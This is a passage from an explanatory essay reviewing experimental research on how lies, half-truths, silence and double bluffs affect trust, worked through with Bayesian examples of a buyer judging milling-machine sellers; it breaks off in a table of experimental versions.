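On the other hand, trust may not have recovered fully even without lies. After the last round, participants rated their partner's trustworthiness, integrity, honesty and reliability from 1 to 7. The average was 2.2 for a partner that had lied and sent no later message, and 3.5 for one that had never sent a message. The 3.5 is below the scale's midpoint of 4, although most participants were passing that partner their money again.

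The design leaves some doubt about how much of the damage came from the lies. The false notes raised passing in round 2 by 0.35, so more of the deceived participants handed over $6 and got nothing back. Some of their later distrust may have come from that loss. Schweitzer and colleagues noticed that people who passed early tended to recover faster, which would have the opposite effect, but they did not assign early losses at random and so can't separate the effect of the lies from that of the losses.

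The lies were also broken promises rather than false statements of fact. Someone can promise sincerely and then change their mind, though a partner that writes "really" and again returns nothing is hard to excuse. More importantly, the note before round 3 was another promise about the same thing from the same partner, and people unsurprisingly discounted it. A seller that lied about a bearing and now offers a refund is making a different kind of statement, and buyers might be more willing to believe it.

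### Lies that help the person deceived

Every participant in *Promises and lies* met a partner that took all the money twice, so we can't learn from the experiment how much a lie damages trust when it does no harm. Levine and Schweitzer (2015) argue in *Prosocial lies* that most research on deception has this problem, because the lies it studies are also selfish. They set out to separate the effects of deception from those of selfishness.

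In the main game, a sender sees that a coin has landed on heads and tells a receiver either "heads" or "tails". The receiver, who knows nothing else, then guesses how the coin landed. If the guess is correct, the sender gets $2 and the receiver gets nothing, while a wrong guess gives the sender $1.75 and the receiver $1. By lying, the sender gives up 25 cents so that the receiver gets a dollar. The receiver then learns all of this and plays a trust game with the same sender.

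Of 121 participants, 56 percent passed money to a sender that had lied to them and 32 percent to one that had told the truth. Gratitude alone doesn't explain this, because 39 percent trusted the liar and 21 percent the truth-teller when participants only learned how the sender had treated somebody else. When the lie left the sender no worse off, or even slightly better off, 63 percent trusted the liar and 37 percent the truth-teller.

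These comparisons set a kind lie against a selfish truth, so the liar benefits both from being kind and from being compared with someone selfish. In a larger experiment with 974 people, Levine and Schweitzer also reversed the payoffs for some senders, making honesty generous and lying selfish.

| What participants knew about the sender | Passed money | Trust rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Helped the receiver by telling the truth | 66% | 4.71 |
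| Helped the receiver by lying | 71% | 4.68 |
| Nothing about its choice | 47% | 3.22 |
| Took the money by telling the truth | 28% | 2.18 |
| Took the money by lying | 22% | 1.73 |

Selfishness lowered passing more than lying did. Passing was 19 percentage points lower after a selfish truth than when the sender's choice was unknown, and only 6 points lower still after a selfish lie. Levine and Schweitzer found no reliable effect of lying on passing, though the selfish liar's trust rating was clearly lower than the selfish truth-teller's.

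Six points is far from the 0.37 in *Promises and lies*, but the lies were very different. Here the participant had only heard about one lie, told to a stranger about a coin. In *Promises and lies*, the partner had lied to the participant twice about how much money it would return, which was exactly what the participant had to predict next. Trust in the selfish sender was also already so low that a lie could not reduce it much further.

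The trust game may be the wrong test for a buyer. It measures whether the partner will share, while someone buying a milling machine usually wants to know whether a statement is true. Levine and Schweitzer designed the Rely-or-Verify game to test trust in statements. A red player reports whether the amount of money in a jar of coins is odd or even, and a blue player can rely on the report or pay to check it.

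| | Blue relies | Blue verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Red's report is true | Red $0.75, Blue $1.50 | Red $0.50, Blue $1.00 |
| Red's report is false | Red $1.50, Blue nothing | Red nothing, Blue $1.00 |

Checking guarantees the blue player $1. Relying pays $1.50 if the report is true, so it is the better choice only when the chance of truth is above two-thirds. In equilibrium the red player tells the truth exactly two-thirds of the time and the blue player relies 40 percent of the time. (The paper gives one-third for the red player, which seems to be the chance of a false report.)

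Levine and Schweitzer showed 457 people a partner's record from four coin games. The partner had either lied every time, which benefited the receiver, or told the truth every time, at the receiver's expense. Some participants then played the trust game with this partner, and others played Rely-or-Verify. In the trust game, 57 percent passed money to the liar and 40 percent to the truth-teller. But in Rely-or-Verify, 37 percent relied on the liar and 57 percent on the truth-teller.

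In a pilot study, 31 percent of players relied on a partner they knew nothing about. Players relied no less often on the partner that had told four kind lies. The lies seem to have kept that partner from gaining the trust that four honest reports would have built, but not to have lowered trust below its starting level. This comparison is rough because the pilot drew on a different pool of people.

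Mayer and colleagues' distinction between benevolence and integrity fits these results well. A buyer that catches a seller in a kind lie could reasonably trust it with a deposit and still have a mechanic inspect the bearing.

### Apologies and denials

The apology's failure surprised Schweitzer and colleagues, because earlier studies had mostly found that apologies help. Most of those studies asked people to judge a wrongdoer in a story, whereas participants in *Promises and lies* had dealt with the wrongdoer themselves and had to decide whether to risk more money. The apology they read was also fairly poor. The note contained an admission of greed but no mention of the false promises, no explanation and no offer of compensation.

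Apologies that people write themselves may restore trust better than the one in *Promises and lies*, where everyone who got an apology read the same three sentences. In *Building and rebuilding trust with promises and apologies*, Schniter, Sheremeta and Sznycer (2013) let the second player in a trust game make promises and decide whether to keep them. They then announced an unexpected second game and let this player send a message before it began. According to *Predictable and predictive emotions* (2014), people known to have broken trust often use promises and apologies effectively to win it back. One possible reason is that self-written messages vary, so a receiver can respond to the convincing ones.

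The effect of an apology also depends on what it admits. Schweitzer and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Kim and others in which participants played a manager and watched a video of a job interview. The interviewer raised an accusation that the candidate had filed an incorrect tax return in her previous job. If she was accused of incompetence, participants trusted her more when she apologized than when she denied the charge, but if she was accused of dishonesty, they trusted her more when she denied it. *Denial and Empathy* (2019) reviews later experiments on accusations of dishonesty and reports that refusing to confirm or deny the charge did not work well either.

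The earlier example suggests why. After finding a false statement about the bearing, the buyer still put the chance of an honest mistake at 29 percent. A seller that apologizes for lying reduces that chance to zero, although a liar that admits it may be less likely to lie again than one that doesn't. A seller that apologizes for a careless inspection gives up much less, because even competent people make mistakes, and someone who admits to one is more likely to take care next time.

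Denial has this advantage only while the buyer is unsure whether the seller lied. If the buyer has already found the repair quote with the seller's name on it, a denial is another lie. Experiments with unproven accusations are therefore weak evidence of how a seller should respond once the buyer has proof, and they don't show that a guilty seller deserves more trust for denying the lie.

A recent replication supports the finding about competence. Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, showed 204 employees in Switzerland a filmed job interview. The candidate's former employer had reported that she forwarded a sensitive email to her whole department. In one version she apologized, saying she hadn't known how to set up a distribution list. In the other she denied responsibility and blamed her supervisor's unclear instructions. Both ended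 with an assurance that it would never happen again. Participants' trust averaged 5.34 out of 7 after the apology and 4.58 after the denial.

Participants then read that the candidate had helped to keep a local volleyball club going. This good news helped her in both versions, but no more after the apology than after the denial. Maliqi and colleagues had expected it to help more after the apology, because people tend to favour news that fits what they already think. The gap between the versions remained, and *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* reports general trust as 5.21 after the apology and 4.50 after the denial. The experiment had no version in which the candidate had been dishonest, so it did not test the more interesting half of the 2004 result.

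Whether an apology for dishonesty is written or spoken may affect how well it repairs trust. In three experiments reported in *Verbal or Written?*, Gao and Yan (2022) found that a written apology repaired trust better than a spoken one after a failure of integrity, while a spoken one worked better after a failure of competence.

In close relationships, remorse seems to matter more than it did in the trust game. *How Can I Trust You Again?*, a survey of people whose romantic partners had betrayed them, found that trust had recovered by an average of about one scale point from its low. Recovery correlated with the partner's remorse and acceptance of responsibility (0.55), with openness (0.44) and with monitoring of the partner (0.39). But respondents were describing their own experiences from memory, and someone who has forgiven a partner may well remember more remorse than someone who hasn't.

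### An early breach and a late one

The partner in *Promises and lies* behaved badly from the first round, which may be the worst time to do it. In *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot*, Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008) tested the effect of timing with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

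Lount and colleagues ran an experiment twice, with 138 students and then 108, in which the other player was a computer program. The program defected twice in a row, either at the very start, after 5 cooperative trials or after 10, and then cooperated for 30 trials. For a control group, the program never defected. After 20 of the 30 trials, the experimenters announced that ten remained. They used participants' cooperation in these last ten trials as their measure of trust, because participants had less and less to gain from keeping the other player cooperative.

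| When the program defected | Cooperation in the last ten trials, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trials 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% |
| Trials 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% |
| Trials 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% |
| Never | 88% | 83% |

Twenty cooperative trials in a row did not make up for an immediate breach, but people forgave a late breach almost completely. The second experiment also asked participants what they thought of the other player and how angry they were. The poor opinion they formed right after an immediate breach statistically accounted for their lower cooperation at the end. Their anger, which had largely faded by then, did not.

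On the last trial, when cooperating could bring no future reward, people who had experienced any breach, even a late one, cooperated slightly less than those who hadn't. Lount and colleagues found this difference only by pooling both experiments, and it was barely significant on a one-sided test.

Under Bayes' rule with fixed types, order alone can't explain this. The late group had seen ten more cooperative trials than the immediate group, which would justify slightly more trust, but ten extra trials should hardly matter after so many good ones. First impressions seem to affect how people interpret everything that follows. That could be a mistake, or people could sensibly believe that someone who defects at once, unprovoked, is a different sort of player from someone who defects after ten good turns.

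Lount and colleagues suggest that timing may explain why the apology failed in *Promises and lies*, since apologies had worked in experiments where the breach came later. The program in their own experiment defected but never lied, so the effect of timing on lies is still a guess. If timing matters for lies too, the long-run fall of 0.37 is probably too high for a seller that lies after years of honest dealing. A buyer that easily forgives late lies gives sellers a reason to save their lies for a large sale.

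### Whether people think character can change

Some people forgive quickly and others never do, even when the counterpart behaves identically. Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Wood (2010), in *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery*, traced part of the difference to whether people believe moral character can change. Those who believed it can were more likely to trust a counterpart again after an apology and good behaviour than those who thought it fixed. A simple message was enough to induce either belief.

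In terms of Bayes' rule, a person who believes in change assumes the counterpart's type can change. The earlier buyer assumed honest sellers never err, so its trust stayed at zero after one falsehood. If it also believes that 5 in every 100 exposed liars reform for good, its odds on honesty start again at 1 to 19. Each true statement doubles those odds, because a seller that hasn't reformed still lies half the time, and seven true statements bring its trust back above 80 percent.

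An apology may work partly by raising that 5 percent. If so, even a sincere-sounding apology should have no effect on someone who thinks liars never change. That fits the 2010 result, though the experiment didn't measure how likely participants thought reform was.

People who believe that others can't change are sometimes more lenient toward someone who deceived them. In *Perceptions of High Integrity Can Persist After Deception*, Haselhuhn, Schweitzer, Kray and colleagues (2017) studied people who learned after a negotiation that their counterpart had deceived them. Those who thought negotiating ability is fixed kept their good first impression of the counterpart's integrity and did not treat the deception as an ethical violation, while those who thought it can change lowered their opinion.

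The two papers concern different beliefs, one about moral character and the other about negotiating skill, so their findings may not apply to the same people. If they do, a buyer that thinks people never change would be slow to stop buying from a dishonest seller it had liked from the start, and just as slow to return to one it had stopped trusting.

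## Whether lies, half-truths and withholding damage trust differently

Most of the deceivers in these experiments told lies or broke promises. A seller that wants to hide a worn bearing can often do so without either, by telling a half-truth or saying nothing. A buyer that finds out must then decide whether to hold this against the seller as much as a lie.

### Half-truths that come to light

Rogers and colleagues had 80 students each sell a plot of land, face to face, to a research assistant working from a script. The land was worth at most $44 million for housing but more than $60 million for commercial use. The buyer represented a firm that had built only houses but was now planning a commercial development. The researchers prompted every seller to ask what the buyer planned to build. Some buyers admitted the plan and some said they would build houses. Others replied, "We have only ever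 developed residential property before", which was true.

| | Truth | Half-truth | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who thought the buyer planned a commercial development | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Lowest price sellers would accept, in millions | $53.6 | $46.5 | $45.2 |
| Trust in the buyer before the reveal (1 to 7) | 4.67 | 5.05 | 4.82 |
| Rating of the buyer's honesty after the reveal (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 2.98 | 2.32 |

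The half-truth deceived people almost as well as the lie and saved the buyer almost as much money. Sellers then opened an envelope that revealed the buyer's real plan. Trust fell by 2.24 points after a lie and by 1.85 after a half-truth. Sellers' interest in dealing with the buyer again fell by about 2.1 points in both groups. (For the honest buyer, the paper reports that trust did not change, but also gives a change of 0.56 points, more than four standard errors from zero. One of the two must be wrong.)

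In an online version, 155 people imagined the same kind of sale and then learned what the buyer had known. Their trust in the buyer averaged 2.18 after a lie, 2.54 after a half-truth and 3.54 after an honest answer.

Half-truths damaged trust less than lies in both of Rogers and colleagues' experiments, by 0.39 and 0.36 points, but neither difference was statistically significant. Rogers and colleagues therefore treat the two as equally damaging, though a non-significant difference isn't evidence of equality, especially in experiments this small. Going by the published standard errors, the true difference in either experiment could be as high as 1.0 or as low as −0.3, which would make the half-truth slightly worse than the lie. Pooling the two experiments gives a best estimate of 0.37 and a range from about −0.1 to 0.8. In the online experiment, a lie lowered trust by 1.36 points compared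 with an honest answer, so a half-truth might do as much damage as a lie or less than half as much.

Neither experiment had a group in which the buyer simply kept quiet, so neither shows how withholding compares. The online experiment may have included some withholding by accident. All its participants learned that the buyer had known the land would soon be rezoned, which made it more valuable. The honest buyer had admitted to planning a commercial development but hadn't mentioned the rezoning. That could be why trust in him was also below the scale's midpoint of 4.

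Participants in both experiments also got clear proof of what the buyer had known. A buyer of milling machines may have no such proof of what the seller knew, so the seller's remark about cutting steel this morning could be innocent.

Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, has faced allegations of falsified data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, a web page where the paper's authors record who collected the data for each study, three of her four co-authors state that she helped to collect data only for a pilot survey of executives. The fourth, Richard Zeckhauser, answered "don't know" for every study. If the three are right, she did not collect the trust data.

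### How people judge their own half-truths

The pilot survey asked 184 executives how they behave in negotiations. In at least some negotiations, 52 percent used half-truths, 57 percent withheld information and 21 percent lied. Thirty-two percent considered their half-truths honest, compared with 23 percent for withholding and 5 percent for lies.

An experiment with 550 people found a similar preference. Participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start, and a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Half could choose between the truth and a lie, and half between the truth and a half-truth about how well the car had started in freezing weather. The lie gave them an 80 percent chance of winning a dollar, the half-truth 60 percent and the truth 30 percent. Even so, 71 percent of those offered the half-truth chose it, compared with 55 percent of those offered the lie.

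A buyer should infer less about a seller's willingness to lie from a half-truth than from a lie. If all the executives who lied also used half-truths, only about 40 percent of those who used half-truths (21 out of 52) lied. The figure is rough because it relies on people admitting to deception and comes from the one study whose data Gino helped to collect.

People misled by a half-truth judge the speaker more harshly than speakers judge themselves. In another experiment by Rogers and colleagues, 258 people imagined either selling a car by telling a half-truth about its engine or buying the car and later learning what the seller had hidden. They rated the seller on a seven-point scale that combined honesty, trustworthiness and lack of deceptiveness. Those in the seller's role rated themselves 3.42 on average, compared with 2.49 from those in the buyer's role.

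The gap was wider when 98 pairs negotiated over live chat. Buyers told to use half-truths rated their own honesty at 5.0, while their sellers rated it at 2.8. Buyers told to be honest also rated their own honesty higher than their sellers did, at 6.1 compared with 4.6. The gap was therefore about 0.7 points larger for half-truths, a difference that was only marginally significant. A fifth of the buyers told to be honest used half-truths anyway, which also blurs the comparison.

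A seller that protests "but everything I told you was true" may well believe it has done nothing seriously wrong. If so, its protest is sincere, but it has less reason to behave differently next time.

A half-truth looks worse, at least to the person telling it, when it answers a direct question. Rogers and colleagues told 255 people to imagine they were selling a car. The buyer remarked, "I assume the engine has problems", and they answered with true statements about how well the car drove. For some of them, the buyer had added, "Is that correct?" These people rated their own conduct lower on the same combined scale (2.74, against 3.41 for the rest) and felt more obliged to say something about the engine. The abstract presents this as a finding about how targets react, but all the raters were playing the seller. Buyers might well be angrier about a half-truth too if they had asked a direct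 question, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Judgements of withholding

People generally judge withholding less harshly than lying. Hajimu Hayashi and colleagues at Kobe University found this leniency in both children and adults, according to Medical Xpress' *Children, as well as adults, are more lenient towards 'lies of omission'* (2021). People also find withholding easier. In four experiments reported in *Legitimate lies* (2016), participants who stood to gain were more likely to withhold the truth than to state a falsehood.

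*The omission strategy* proposes that people choose omissions because they expect others to condemn them less. If so, a buyer should be careful about excusing omissions. A seller that keeps quiet because buyers forgive silence has planned its deception as much as one that lies.

The person being deceived may also judge silence differently from the person keeping quiet. *The surprising costs of silence* (2018) reports seven experiments with 3,883 people on well-meant deception. Speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie, while their targets often thought the reverse. Speakers gave more weight to their own guilt, and targets to whether the deception helped or harmed them. A buyer that judges by harm has no reason to prefer silence about a bearing to a lie about it, though these experiments didn't involve selfish silence.

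Moral judgements are an imperfect guide to trust. In the coin games described earlier, people trusted a kind liar with their money but relied less on what the liar told them. The direct test would be to rerun the land sale with a fourth group, in which the seller mistakenly assumes the land is for houses and the buyer doesn't correct the mistake.

### What silence should tell a buyer

Economists have an argument that withholding shouldn't work. Suppose milling machines come in five grades, from 1 (worst) to 5, all equally common. Every seller knows its machine's grade and can prove it at no cost, but can't lie about it. If all the sellers keep quiet, the buyer expects the average grade, 3.

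1. Sellers of grades 4 and 5 can do better than this, so they prove their grades. The silent sellers now have grades 1 to 3, with an average of 2.
2. The sellers of grade 3 can now do better by speaking up, which leaves grades 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5.
3. The sellers of grade 2 then speak up as well.

Only sellers of grade 1 machines have nothing to gain by speaking, so the buyer should assume that any silent seller has the worst machine. Economists call this unravelling. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) trace the idea to several papers from 1978 to 1981 and say it has encouraged policies that make disclosure cheap and verifiable, such as giving restaurants hygiene scorecards they can choose to display.

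The argument assumes that every seller is informed and that buyers know this. Suppose instead that 30 percent of machines are faulty and only half the sellers know the condition of theirs. A seller that knows its machine is sound shows a test certificate. One that knows of a fault says nothing, and one that doesn't know has nothing to say. Out of 100 sellers, 35 show a certificate. The 65 silent ones consist of

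- 15 that know about a fault and are hiding it
- 15 that have a faulty machine without knowing it
- 35 that have a sound machine without knowing it.

Silence therefore raises the chance of a fault from 30 percent to 30 in 65, or about 46 percent. The effect is much stronger when more sellers are informed:

| Sellers that know their machine's condition | Chance of a fault if the seller is silent | Chance that a silent seller is hiding a fault |
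|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 25% | 36% | 9% |
| 50% | 46% | 23% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

When some sellers don't know about their machines' faults, buyers can't tell them from sellers that know and stay silent. Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021), in *Deceptive Communication*, trace this point to accounting research from the 1980s, which explained why firms with bad news can stay quiet when investors can't distinguish them from firms with no news. The uncertainty remains after a buyer discovers the fault. In the half-informed market, 15 of the 30 silent sellers with faulty machines didn't know, so when a buyer finds a worn bearing after a silent sale, there is only an even chance that the seller deceived it.

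Listening carefully to the seller probably won't help much. In *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2026) had 145 people follow a man who met two others along the way. When interviewed afterwards, some left out one or both meetings. The study compared only the parts of the story that everyone could tell truthfully, and found that those who were withholding gave more generic details, such as "eventually we got to the park", whether they had left out one meeting or two. But an honest seller that knows little about its machine would also give generic details.

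### How people read silence in practice

Jin and colleagues tested unravelling with 324 people, who played a game for 45 rounds. In each round, people were paired anonymously at random. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was higher.

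In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should have reported it. Over 90 percent of those with a 4 or 5 did, and over 80 percent of those with a 3. But only 45 percent of those with a 2 reported it, and 11 percent of those with a 1. Senders with a 2 earned more by staying silent, because receivers weren't suspicious enough. Without feedback on earlier rounds, receivers guessed about 2.3 on average after silence. In a second version with numbers from 1 to 10, they guessed 3.4 on average after silence, while the hidden numbers averaged only 2.6.

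Receivers knew that senders rarely reported a 1, but they underestimated how many reported a 2 or 3, so they thought silence hid middling numbers more often than it did. Many people who withheld cleverly as senders were naive as receivers. Multiplying the stakes by ten made no clear difference to receivers' losses, and neither did showing people how often senders had reported each number.

Immediate feedback helped. Some participants learned the number after every round, and those who had guessed too high guessed lower the next time a sender stayed silent. By the last 15 rounds, they had almost stopped overestimating. This is close to an experiment on how people react to discovering withholding, but partners changed every round, so participants learned to distrust silence in general rather than a particular sender. The result also suggests that buyers of milling machines will learn slowly,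 because they buy few machines and may not discover a fault for months.

Sellers who are required to disclose information truthfully can still mislead buyers. In *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2022), senders had to report their information truthfully but could make the report needlessly complicated. They did so more than half the time and profited from it, because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading complicated reports. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) found that senders also profited from vague reports. When the rules required precision, the reports became easier to understand, but fewer senders reported at all, and naive receivers misinterpreted their silence. A buyer that insists on precise answers may therefore get fewer half-truths but more withholding.

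### Lies and evasions in the same game

Alempaki and colleagues put lies, half-truths and silence into one game, in three experiments with 3,615 people. A spin of a wheel comes up red 55 percent of the time and blue 45 percent. The sender sees the colour in 70 percent of games and always earns more if the receiver guesses red. The receiver earns more for guessing correctly. A sender that sees blue can either admit it or use a single form of deception, which depends on the group:

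- a direct lie, that the colour is red
- feigned ignorance
- a half-truth, that red was more likely than blue
- silence.

Senders who truly didn't see the colour automatically sent whichever evasive message their group used, so receivers couldn't tell them from deceivers.

About half the senders who saw blue chose to deceive. They told direct lies least often, and used half-truths and silence significantly more. They expected receivers to believe a direct lie at least as readily, so they weren't choosing evasion because they thought it worked better. Receivers found the lie most convincing. After allowing for receivers' own beliefs, they were 13 percentage points less likely to guess red after the half-truth than after the lie, 23 points less likely after feigned ignorance and 26 points less likely after silence.

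Alempaki and colleagues attribute this to naivety, because receivers expected the same amount of deception in every group yet trusted some messages more than others. That explanation is only partly right. In 100 games, a sender sees red 30 times and blue 40 times. If half of those who see blue lie, receivers hear "red" 50 times and it is true 30 times, or 60 percent. An evasive message also arrives 50 times, 30 from senders who didn't see the colour and 20 from deceivers, but the colour is red in 25 of these, or 50 percent. Receivers were therefore right to trust the direct statement more. They had no reason to trust the half-truth more than silence, because both come from the same mix of uninformed and deceptive senders.

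The forms also differ in what the receiver can prove afterwards. A receiver that hears "red", guesses red and gets the lower payoff knows that the sender lied. After an evasion, the same payoff shows only that the colour was blue, which the sender may not have known. In one of the experiments, the researchers removed this excuse by warning senders that receivers would find out. Deception through silence fell from 54 to 45 percent. The other forms fell too, but not by a statistically significant amount, and half-truths remained more common than direct lies. Deceivers may therefore rely more on being able to deny the deception when they stay silent than when they tell half-truths, though this experiment took place seven weeks after the first and with different people.

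### Truths meant to be disbelieved

Unlike a half-truth, which the buyer must believe, a double bluff works only if the buyer doesn't believe the seller. Suppose a buyer has already caught a seller lying, and the seller makes most of its profit on an old machine. The seller truthfully warns the buyer that the old machine has a bad bearing. The buyer suspects that the seller is steering it towards a more expensive machine, so it buys the old one.

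Sutter counted such senders by asking what they expected the receiver to choose. Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024), in *Who's the deceiver?*, point out that a deceiver may also lie when answering that question. They added a second game with the same choices, in which the sender's message decides the option and the receiver can only read it, so a double bluff is useless. If a sender told the truth in the first game while expecting disbelief, but sends the selfish false message in the second, they were probably bluffing the first time. A sender who expected disbelief but tells the truth in both games was probably honest but pessimistic about being believed.

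About 40 percent of the senders whom the older method would have labelled double bluffers turned out to be pessimists of this kind, but about a quarter of those it would have labelled honest may have been bluffing and then hidden it when asked. Some senders of false messages said they had expected the receiver to choose the other option, as though they had meant to help, but about 70 percent of them seem to have been making excuses. Overall, the new method put the share of senders who meant to deceive at 62.5 percent, compared with 49.1 percent under the old one.

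These figures assume that a sender's intentions are the same in both games. Some people might sincerely tell the truth at first, then give in to temptation when a false message is certain to pay. Even so, the experiment gives reason not to trust what senders say about their own motives, which is how a buyer would usually try to learn them.

Nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to trust a double bluffer again. Such a deceiver would be unusually hard to catch, because the record shows a true warning that the buyer chose to ignore. A buyer that keeps count of true and false statements would even raise the seller's score. *How to Lie If You Must* (2025) describes another deceptive use of the truth, in which a sender is consistently honest to build trust and exploit it later. Unlike the double bluffer's warning, these true statements are meant to be believed, but they also count in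 the sender's favour.

### What each form tells the buyer

The table applies Bayes' rule to each discovery, starting each time from 80 percent trust. For silence, it again assumes that half the sellers know their machine's condition. It also reuses the guess from the cracked guard example that an honest seller volunteers a known fault 60 percent of the time and a dishonest one 20 percent. The figures for the half-truth are also guesses.

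| What the buyer discovers | Probability if the seller is honest | Probability if it is dishonest | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence about a fault, with no proof that the seller knew | 70% | 90% | 76% |
| Silence about a fault the seller knew of | 40% | 80% | 67% |
| A half-truth about a fault the seller knew of | 10% | 50% | 44% |
| A false statement, with no proof that the seller knew | 5% | 50% | 29% |

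Proof that the seller knew of the fault greatly lowers trust after a false statement, as the repair quote did in the earlier example, but hardly changes it after silence, because even honest sellers in this market often fail to mention faults. The ranking can change with local custom, though. Where the law requires sellers to declare known faults, an honest seller might stay silent only 2 percent of the time, and proof that a silent seller knew would then lower trust to about 9 percent.

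A lie and a half-truth also give the buyer different clues about what the seller will do next. A seller that lied about a bearing has shown that it will state falsehoods about things that affect the sale, so the buyer should put little trust in its next assurance about a bearing without a test run. A seller that used a half-truth was willing to mislead but may have been reluctant to say anything false, so the buyer could still rely on what it literally says. If it says that a machine ran well this morning, the buyer should ask how long it ran and whether it has ever overheated.

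A seller that withheld bad news has shown only that the buyer can't count on it to volunteer such news. It may still answer honestly when asked. Rogers and colleagues cite earlier negotiation research in which direct questions made people far more likely to reveal a problem, although some lied instead. Asking is useful even if the seller lies, because a false written answer is much easier to prove than withholding.

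Asking a possible double bluffer more questions doesn't help, since the buyer can't tell whether to believe the answers or believe the opposite. The buyer should pay for the two-hour test run and ignore what the seller says about the bearing.

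## Allowing for a counterpart who plans around your suspicion

So far the buyer has treated a seller's record as evidence of its type, as if the seller would have behaved the same way had no one been tracking it. But a seller that knows how buyers judge it can plan its record. A dishonest seller has good reason to make four honest sales if they will lead a buyer to trust it when buying an expensive machine.

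*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives it doesn't know. The other may be a friend or an enemy, and it can show that it is reliable only through its actions. A friend becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy can become credible in the same way, and it acts as a friend until it would gain more from a lie than from keeping its credibility.

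Suppose a dishonest seller makes $200 on each honest sale and could make an extra $1,000 on one sale by lying, but a buyer that discovers the lie will never come back. With eight more sales to come, lying would cost the seller $1,600 in lost business, so it stays honest. With four to come, it would lose only $800, so it lies. Even with eight to come, it lies if doing so would add $5,000 to a sale. A long honest record is therefore least reassuring when the stakes suddenly rise or the relationship is about to end.

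Until then, the buyer benefits from its enemy's accurate information. Sobel uses this to explain how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts.

During the Second World War, the Germans gained control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network that reported to Moscow by radio. They kept transmitting and at first sent accurate, important information, probably so that Moscow would believe a false report at a key moment. The psychologist Robert Cialdini describes a waiter named Vincent who did something similar for tips. Vincent would tell the first guest to order at a large table that their choice of starter wasn't good that evening and suggest a cheaper one. The table then trusted him when he recommended expensive wine.

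Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in such models, an agent typically builds trust and then exploits it, which destroys the trust. In their own model, the target already knows that it faces an adversary, but not whether the adversary has secret intelligence. The adversary delays using what it has learned so that it seems ignorant, and the target acts more openly as a result. Similarly, a buyer that has correctly identified a seller as dishonest can still misjudge how much the seller knows.

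### Four truths and a lie

Economists at a laboratory in Paris tested how people respond to a sender that may be building up credibility for a later lie. They ran sessions between 2007 and 2019 with 417 people, mostly students. The game had twenty periods, each with a hidden state that was equally likely to be 0 or 1. The sender knew the state and sent a message about it, and the receiver then chose any number from 0 to 1. The receiver lost the square of the distance between that number and the state, and human senders earned more the further off the receiver was. A receiver who saw a 30 percent chance of a lie did best to choose a number 0.3 away from the message, so the economists could infer from each choice how much the receiver trusted the message.

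The fifth period counted five times as much as any other. After each period, the receiver found out whether the message had been true. Two of the ten senders were machines that always told the truth. Receivers knew this and that human senders lied half the time on average. The experimenters set that rate by giving each human sender a quota of 9 to 11 false messages. In the baseline version, nobody told receivers what the human senders were trying to achieve.

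About 28 percent of human senders told the truth for four periods and lied in the fifth. To see why this caught people out, take a receiver who assumes that dishonest senders lie at random, half the time, in every period. Each true message then doubles the odds that the sender is a machine. The odds start at 1 to 4, and after four true messages they are

1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4/1,

or 80 percent. The other 20 percent of such senders are dishonest and lie half the time, so the chance of a lie in the fifth period is 10 percent. If every dishonest sender instead waits for the fifth period, both kinds of sender look the same until then. The true messages have a likelihood ratio of 1, the odds stay at 1 to 4, and the chance of a lie is 80 percent.

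| Period, with no lie so far | Chance of a lie if dishonest senders lie at random | Chance of a lie if they all wait for period 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 0% |
| 4 | 17% | 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 80% |

Both columns use Bayes' rule correctly and differ only in the assumption about how a dishonest sender behaves. The first column's assumption is true on average, since human senders lied half the time, but they did not spread their lies evenly.

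The actual risk was between the two. Out of 100 senders, 20 were machines and about 22 were people who told four truths and then lied. Hardly any of the other people told the truth in all five periods. So after four true messages, the fifth was a lie slightly more than half the time. On average, receivers acted as though the chance was about 29 percent, down from 33 percent in the first period.

Of the receivers who had seen four truths, 57 percent trusted each message more than the last, including the fifth. Another 24 percent grew more trusting for four periods, then trusted the fifth message less. This more careful group earned 695 points over the five periods, compared with 615 for the first group.

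### Why every liar doesn't wait

If waiting works so well, we might expect all dishonest senders to wait. The table shows how much a sender would earn over the first five periods, depending on what the receiver expects.

| The sender's plan | Receiver thinks liars lie at random | Receiver thinks all liars wait for period 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lie in period 1 | 2.36 | 3.00 |
| Tell four truths, then lie | 4.41 | 0.20 |
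| Tell five truths | 0.41 | 3.20 |

Waiting to lie is the best plan against the first receiver but fails badly against the second, who believes the early messages completely and the fifth hardly at all. Against the second receiver, the sender should either lie at once, while still trusted, or double bluff by telling the truth in the fifth period and benefiting from being disbelieved.

In equilibrium, receivers know how often dishonest senders wait to lie, and just enough of those senders wait that every plan in use earns the same. In the baseline version, this would mean about 14 percent of human senders waiting, but twice as many did. Those who waited earned 361 points over the five periods, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier, so receivers weren't suspicious enough to remove the advantage of waiting.

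The economists also tried four variations:

| Version | Senders predicted to wait and lie, in equilibrium | Senders who did |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14% | 28% |
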